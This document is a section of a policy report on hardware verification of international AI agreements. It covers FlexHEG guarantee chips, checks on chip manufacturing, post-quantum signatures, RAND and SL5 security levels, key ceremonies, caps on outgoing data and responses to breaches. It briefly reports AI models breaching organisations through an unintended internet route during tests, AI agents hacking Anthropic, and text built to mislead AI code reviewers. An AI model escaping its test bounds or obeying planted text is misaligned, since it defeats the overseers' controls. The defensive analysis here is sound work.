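FlexHEG still needs somebody to design and manufacture the guarantee processor. Its advantage is that rivals could plausibly check this chip, whereas nobody can fully check a GPU.

Publishing the design is a natural starting point. OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip, and Caliptra is an open security block that chip makers can build into data-centre processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest using such projects directly, with more funding. They warn that an expert could still hide a subtle weakness in a published design, so each side should have to justify every design choice to the other. A suspicious state might insist on designing the chip from scratch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that open processors are far slower than the best AI hardware, so they could replace the guarantee processor but not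 the GPU it monitors.

Publishing a chip's design also does not prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors could photograph the layers of sampled chips and compare them with the plans. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000 and imaging some or all of those in detail. The sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one altered device if the factory had altered 1,000, but about a 10 per cent chance if it had altered 100. Inspectors might also fail to recognise a change that affected only the chemical treatment of the silicon.

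Chips from older production lines would be easier to image because their parts are larger. More countries have such lines, so rivals could run one together, as Harack and colleagues suggest for network devices. But a chip from an older line might be too slow to encrypt 800 gigabits per second, the capacity of a modern network card, or to repeat half a per cent of a Blackwell GPU's work. A joint factory could instead make a slower chip that only holds the keys and signs reports, with faster hardware doing the rest under its supervision.

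Aarne and Petrie also describe how to supervise a factory. Its machines could require an international inspector's approval before making any other design, and each batch could go to a randomly chosen testing centre. Customers would receive random selections of devices, so a spy agency could not arrange to buy a batch it had tampered with.

If the two sides cannot cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would work only if both gave the same output. A backdoor in one would then not be enough to forge a report. But either side could shut the device down by making its processor give a different output. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and accepting the majority output, though this would need a third maker that both sides trusted. Both arrangements also need a trustworthy enclosure around the part that compares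 the outputs. Aarne and Petrie propose nesting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

Several independent parties could also vouch for the keys. Everyone who monitored production could record each chip's public key as the chip left the factory and publish their own list. If the maker later certified a chip that did not exist, its key would be missing from the other lists. This seems to be one of the most useful ideas in the series, because it removes the maker's sole control over certificates and requires no new hardware. The lists would not reveal whether a key had been copied, so the chips would still have to generate their keys internally.

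| Check | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open design, reviewed by both sides | Weaknesses in the plans | Chips that do not match the plans |
| Imaging of sampled chips | Added or altered circuits | Changes to the silicon's chemistry, and chips outside the sample |
| Supervised production | Swapped or diverted chips | Flaws in the approved design |
| Processors from rival makers | A backdoor in one of them | A flaw that they share |
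| Several lists of public keys | False certificates | Keys extracted from real chips |

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey attacks from design through to manufacturing and also conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. The attacks include malicious circuit designs bought from suppliers, chemical changes to the silicon, and the substitution of one chip for another, and nobody can patch any of these once the chips are in use. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. Cankaya and colleagues cite this work as a reason to avoid shared processors altogether.

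Ilhan and colleagues also want neutral organisations to carry out the checks and companies to have ways to share data without exposing trade secrets. Even then, as Flashbots points out, most people who rely on a chip will never examine one and have to decide whether to believe those who did. For a treaty, the best answer is probably for each government to send its own inspectors.

### Surveillance and control

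Hardware that can refuse to run a program has uses beyond arms control. A government could withhold licences from its critics, and a chip maker could charge for features that a customer's chip already contains. Petrie and Aarne mention a related technology, the Management Engine, a small closed-source processor included in many Intel processors. Its uses include preventing theft and licensing features. FlexHEG would also let AI companies decide which devices could run their models, which would protect the companies from thieves but give them more power over customers.

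Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require approval from several major states, which would be unlikely to agree on a rule that served only one of them. They also argue that a device that only verifies claims gives governments no new power to coerce anyone, and that determined states can already carry out extensive surveillance.

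The technical safeguards are about what the device may send. Under the 2024 design, it would report nothing without the owner's permission, and owners could build each update from published source code. Dalrymple's *flexHEG* (2025) requires that there be no covert surveillance channels. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that the technology could reduce security risks without intrusive surveillance, and calls for publicly funded, open research.

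Open code and a network that the owner can monitor protect well against secret spying but less well against open pressure, because a government can legally require owners to grant permission if they want to use the chips. The requirement that several states approve rules might also come too late. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to grow out of commercial security products and US export controls, so a single company or government might control the updates for some years. The January 2025 export framework they had in mind has since been withdrawn, but another could replace it.

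A device that only verifies claims seems safer to build first, but if its rules can change, a later update might turn it into one that blocks work. Designers could prevent this by making the hardware permanently reject such updates, though FlexHEG would then lose some of the flexibility it is named for.

### When the cryptography has to change

Even an honest manufacturer could lose control of its keys if someone broke the cryptography behind them. Intel's attestation signatures use elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. An attacker with such a computer could calculate the manufacturer's root key and certify any number of chips that don't exist, without an insider at the factory or an interposer on the memory bus.

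Firmware updates can replace some of this cryptography, but a chip's first startup code is fixed in the silicon, along with its method for checking the next piece of firmware. The certified device key may also be permanent. If an elliptic-curve key certifies a chip's new kind of attestation key, an attacker who can break elliptic-curve cryptography can still forge the certificate. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend signatures that resist quantum computers from the start, and cite work by the company zeroRISC to add such signatures to OpenTitan's startup checks.

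ML-DSA, the main US standard for such signatures, is based on mathematical structures called lattices. Its security depends on certain lattice problems being hard even for quantum computers, which nobody has proved.

The threat to elliptic curves is more definite, because Peter Shor worked out a quantum algorithm that breaks them in 1994. As long as nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run it, a Verifier can still accept elliptic-curve attestations. But engineers should avoid building new chips that depend permanently on elliptic curves, or on lattices alone.

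One alternative is SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions and was standardised by NIST as a backup to ML-DSA. Its signatures are slow to produce and are about 8 kilobytes or more, compared with less than 100 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature. That matters little for startup code, which checks only a few signatures each time a machine starts. A chip could use SLH-DSA for the parts that nobody can change and ML-DSA for everyday reports, where a firmware update could later replace the algorithm. Programmable chips, which Petrie and Aarne suggest partly because they are easier to audit, would also let engineers change the cryptographic circuits.

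Under FlexHEG's system of shared approval, requiring four governments' signatures protects against one stolen key. But if all four sign with the same method, an attacker who breaks that method can forge every signature and install new rules on any device. The governments could reduce this risk by signing each update with two unrelated methods.

Verifiers also need to protect their old records. If somebody breaks a signature method in 2030, a Prover could produce a false report and date it 2026. A Verifier that had stored a hash of every report when it arrived could tell that this one was new.

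## Security levels for the verification systems

A verification system brings together secrets that rivals normally keep apart. A neutral data centre might hold one country's model weights, another's test questions and the keys that sign the results. Anyone who broke in could steal secrets from several owners at once. A Prover that broke in could also change a verdict, so it would not need to tamper with its AI chips.

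How strong the defences must be depends on who is likely to attack. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels (SLs) for AI companies. It defines each level by the attacker that level should stop and lists measures that a company would probably need.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
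| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders | Tight control of access to weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
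| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

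The scale covers only the theft of weights. A verification system must also prevent false verdicts, because a system that leaks no secrets could still report that a prohibited model had passed. It must stay in service too, because otherwise a Prover could evade a test it might fail by taking the system offline.

The lists of measures are also likely to become outdated. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leading AI agents can now carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own. A criminal gang in 2026 may therefore manage attacks that RAND in 2024 expected only from a state, and a defender would have to add measures to stay at the same security level.

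### Work on the fifth level

The most detailed successor is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. It plans for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because the group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

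Under the draft, a company would keep its most valuable models in "weight enclaves", inside a network with no connection to the outside world. Only signed code could run there, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. MATS, a research training programme, says the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort with the same goal.

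Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect their own memory even if the CPU is compromised, and to resist physical attacks. They find that products on sale, including NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, do not yet do this.

RAND's newer *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at a broader audience and helps organisations choose safeguards for each stage of an AI system's life. The guide is less reliable on TEEs. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which the memory-bus attacks have disproved for server CPUs. Treaty negotiators would do better to start from the SL5 draft.

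### Where leading laboratories stand

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) adopts a standard of "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this standard is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic's recommendations for the industry name SL4 and cover insiders up to and including the chief executive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic sees some commitments as sensible only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Recommending SL4 does not mean that Anthropic has reached it. In August 2026, Anthropic was still reducing the number of accounts with access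 to weights and starting to block outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Outside estimates are no higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading companies at roughly SL3. *After Mythos*, from the policy institute IAPS, judges most of them vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states, which would put some below SL3. A Prover's weights may therefore be easier to steal from its own building than from a well-run test facility, but a copy in the facility still gives thieves a second place to steal them from.

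### Keys and software builds

An attestation service checks reports from chips and decides which machines to trust. An attacker who stole its signing key could approve any machine, and one who could add a hash to its list of approved programs could do much the same without the key. Changes to the list should therefore need approval from two people, one from each side, and be recorded in a public log.

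The service has to be online to answer requests, but its most important key, the root key, can stay on a disconnected computer. The root key can certify working keys that expire after, for example, a week, so a thief who copied a working key could use it only until it expired. The parties would create the root key in a key ceremony, a supervised procedure that might go like this.

1. Each side brings several identical hardware security modules, which are small computers built to hold keys. The other side picks one at random to use and takes some of the rest apart.
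2. In a shielded room with no network connection, both sides check the hash of the software.
3. The module creates the key from random numbers supplied by both sides, so neither can predict it.
4. The module splits the secret that unlocks the key among several holders.
5. Both sides publish the public key, sign a record of the event and seal the module.

The usual way to split a secret s so that any four of five people can recover it is to hide it in a random curve:

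f(x) = s + ax + bx² + cx³

The holders receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. Four points determine the curve and therefore its value at zero, which is s, but three points leave every possible s equally likely. If the Prover and the Verifier hold two shares each and a neutral country holds one, any four shares include at least one from each side. But either side could block use of the key by withholding its two shares. If three shares were enough, neither side could block use of the key alone, but either could unlock it with the neutral country's help.

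At SL5, RAND recommends having no alternative way to recover a key, because thieves could use it too. A verification body could accept this for a signing key, since it could hold another ceremony to create a new key if it lost the first. It would also have to watch the security of its staff's personal devices. RAND notes that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began through a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and that the flaw had been fixed more than two years earlier.

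An attacker could also put a backdoor in the testing software. Independent, reproducible builds would expose a change made on one side's machines, but not a backdoor in a compiler that both sides used, because both would get the same corrupted file. The two sides could test for a compiler backdoor by rebuilding the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler. The SL5 draft also bans people from writing code interactively inside a weight enclave, so all code has to pass testing and be signed before it goes in.

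Data can carry attacks too. Thiergart and colleagues warn of text written to mislead AI tools that review code, and require companies to isolate all outside data until they have screened it. They admit that nobody can yet detect such content reliably. Screening is harder for a test facility because the Prover's data arrive encrypted and only the protected machines may read them. The facility would have to screen the data inside the TEE, on machines it can wipe afterwards.

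### The test facility and its staff

The building where secret tests are run on secret data needs the strongest protection, because an intruder could attach a device to a server or leave with a drive. The SL5 draft requires continuous, windowless walls, entrances with two interlocking doors, and motion detectors. Racks that hold the most valuable models must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

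Physically disconnecting a facility is much safer than relying on a software setting. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests (Hamit 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A misconfiguration involving the testing firm Irregular had left a route to the internet open, although the models had been told there was none. Irregular's staff contributed to the SL5 draft, so expertise does not prevent this kind of mistake.

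The draft assumes that one company owns the building and that the company's security chief approves it. A facility shared by two rivals would need both sides' approval, and some rules would have to change. For instance, the draft bans microphones and video-conferencing equipment from secure rooms, but Harack and colleagues would use cameras and microphones to detect tampering. The two sides could wire such sensors into the isolated network and treat the recordings as secret.

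RAND lists bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired among the ways to recruit an insider. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with background checks for all and interviews for the upper two. The company would screen people at the top level again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

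Better vetting might not help in a treaty facility, because each government would vet its own people and would choose its spies from those it trusts most. The draft's two-person rule seems more useful, provided each pair includes someone from each side. Nobody could then enter the machine room, change a program or open a rack without a rival watching. The facility could also divide the work so that no one person handles both the tests and the signing keys.

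### A cap on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data protects weights even if every other defence has failed, because frontier models are so large. A model with 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. If the only way out is a channel capped at 1 megabit per second, the time needed to send the model is

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days

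The cap has to be in hardware, since an intruder who controlled the facility's computers could switch off a software limit. It also has to apply to all exits combined, because two channels of 1 megabit per second would halve the time.

Ninety-three days is not very long for an intrusion. RAND notes that most sophisticated intrusions people eventually discover have lasted for years. The thief could also compress the model to 4 bits per parameter, which would lower its quality somewhat but cut the time to 23 days. A cap of about 25 kilobits per second would make stealing the full model take ten years.

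Thiergart and colleagues leave open what the limit should be, and RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits would do more good than harm. That disagreement is mostly about companies, which need to send answers to users and results to researchers, whereas a test facility only has to send out verdicts. If it sent out only 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts a day, it would take about 22 million years to send out the terabyte.

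A compromised machine could hide a message in the signatures on those verdicts, because many signature methods include a random number that the machine could choose. The facility could use a method that allows only one valid signature for each verdict. It could also release verdicts at fixed times, as the gateway does with packets.

### Secrets small enough to escape

A cap does little to protect short secrets. At 1 megabit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a set of 10,000 test questions with 500 characters each leaks in 40 seconds. An attacker who could choose the verdicts could leak a key in about six hours even through the channel for 1,000 verdicts a day. The attacker would have to falsify about half of those verdicts, though, and rerunning a few tests elsewhere would reveal it. A cap also does nothing to verify that any given verdict is true.

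Ideas about how to build better models are just as hard to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's scale to these ideas and lists 44 ways to steal them. Participants in the study's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, the idea behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Such ideas are valuable because they apply to every later model. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

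The people who read the Prover's training code are the most likely to carry ideas out of a test facility. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information so that few people know all of it. For example, an inspector might check only the code that loads the data, while a program checks the rest and returns a pass or fail. Their measures for the top security levels include government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company might reasonably accept strict protection for its weights and much looser protection for its ideas, but it would have to decide beforehand which ideas inspectors may see.

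### Break-ins through suppliers

In October 2026, the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's internal systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers had tried for a few days without success before its AI agents found a way in, in less than 12 hours, through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Inc. Russia, drawing on the *Washington Post*, adds that staff had discussed Anthropic's advanced models in those messages.

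Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems. These systems held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of breaking the rules of its bug-reporting programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

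Both accounts may be largely right, since they concern different secrets. The weights appear to have been safe, but chat messages and meeting transcripts are where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ideas to leak. Cathedral sells security services to the US government and gains from a dramatic story. But Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, examined the findings and also considered them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

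In an earlier case, in April 2026, a group gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model partly because one member worked for a contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location with the help of information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services. The group may have needed the weaknesses at both suppliers to gain access.

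A verification body would also use calendars, chat and travel-booking software. A Prover that broke into them could learn which site inspectors planned to visit next and hide any violations before they arrived. The body could keep such plans on the isolated network, but that would slow ordinary office work. Thiergart and colleagues also propose that companies keep a list of suppliers ranked by importance and hold subcontractors to the same security terms. At SL3, RAND extends this scrutiny even to air conditioners.

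### Finding and surviving a compromise

Attack exercises by outside teams are the best way to find such weaknesses early. At SL3, RAND recommends giving an elite external team ample funding and access to designs and code. At SL4, testers also try to steal the weights. A verification body should also ask its testers to try to forge a verdict. The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic suggests that the rules should state in advance what testers may open and what they must report.

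Some attacks will succeed anyway, so the parties need a plan before the first test.

1. Whoever finds signs of a break-in tells both sides within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, and the facility stops issuing verdicts.
2. The parties revoke the working keys and, if the root key may be at risk, hold a new ceremony.
3. Investigators use the logs to find the earliest date on which the attacker could have been inside. Each side keeps its own copy of the logs, linked by hashes, so neither can rewrite them.
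4. The facility starts again on clean machines and reruns the tests issued since that date, using the Prover's old commitments.
5. The Verifier replaces any exposed questions, and the owners of exposed weights assume that the thief has a copy.

Because intruders can remain hidden for years, both sides would have to keep logs and committed data for years too.

The plan also has to allow for fast security fixes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after telling the software's makers, instead of 90. The company says that if one AI model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If two governments took 60 days to review each update, their attestation service could spend a month online with a publicly known flaw. They could agree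 on a faster review for urgent fixes, or switch the service off until the review was finished. An isolated test facility has somewhat more time, since an attacker cannot reach it over the internet.

### Is SL5 worth waiting for?

SL5 would be expensive and slow for an AI company. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that capping the data leaving each enclave may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. RAND expects companies to give up some efficiency and to rethink how they build data centres, and thinks they will probably need help from national security agencies.

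A test facility would avoid some of these difficulties. It runs a few approved programs, has no researchers who need to try new code every hour, and sends out very little data. It could adopt the isolated network, the two-person rule and a very low cap on output well before a company could. It would still lack AI chips that can resist tampering by their owner, and the years needed to prepare the building would be hard to shorten.

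If the parties to an agreement waited for full SL5, they would probably have no facility before 2028 or 2029. For commercial models, that delay seems hard to justify when the companies are at roughly SL3. A facility with SL3 security and some of the cheaper SL4 and SL5 measures could start sooner. For military models, a single theft could do so much damage that governments would probably refuse anything less than SL5.

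The cheapest protection is to hold fewer secrets for less time. Suppose that a company's model weights have a 5 per cent chance of being stolen from its own building each year. Keeping a permanent copy in an equally secure second facility would raise the total risk to nearly 10 per cent. If the second facility held the weights for only one week a year and then destroyed the drives, it would add about 0.1 percentage points.
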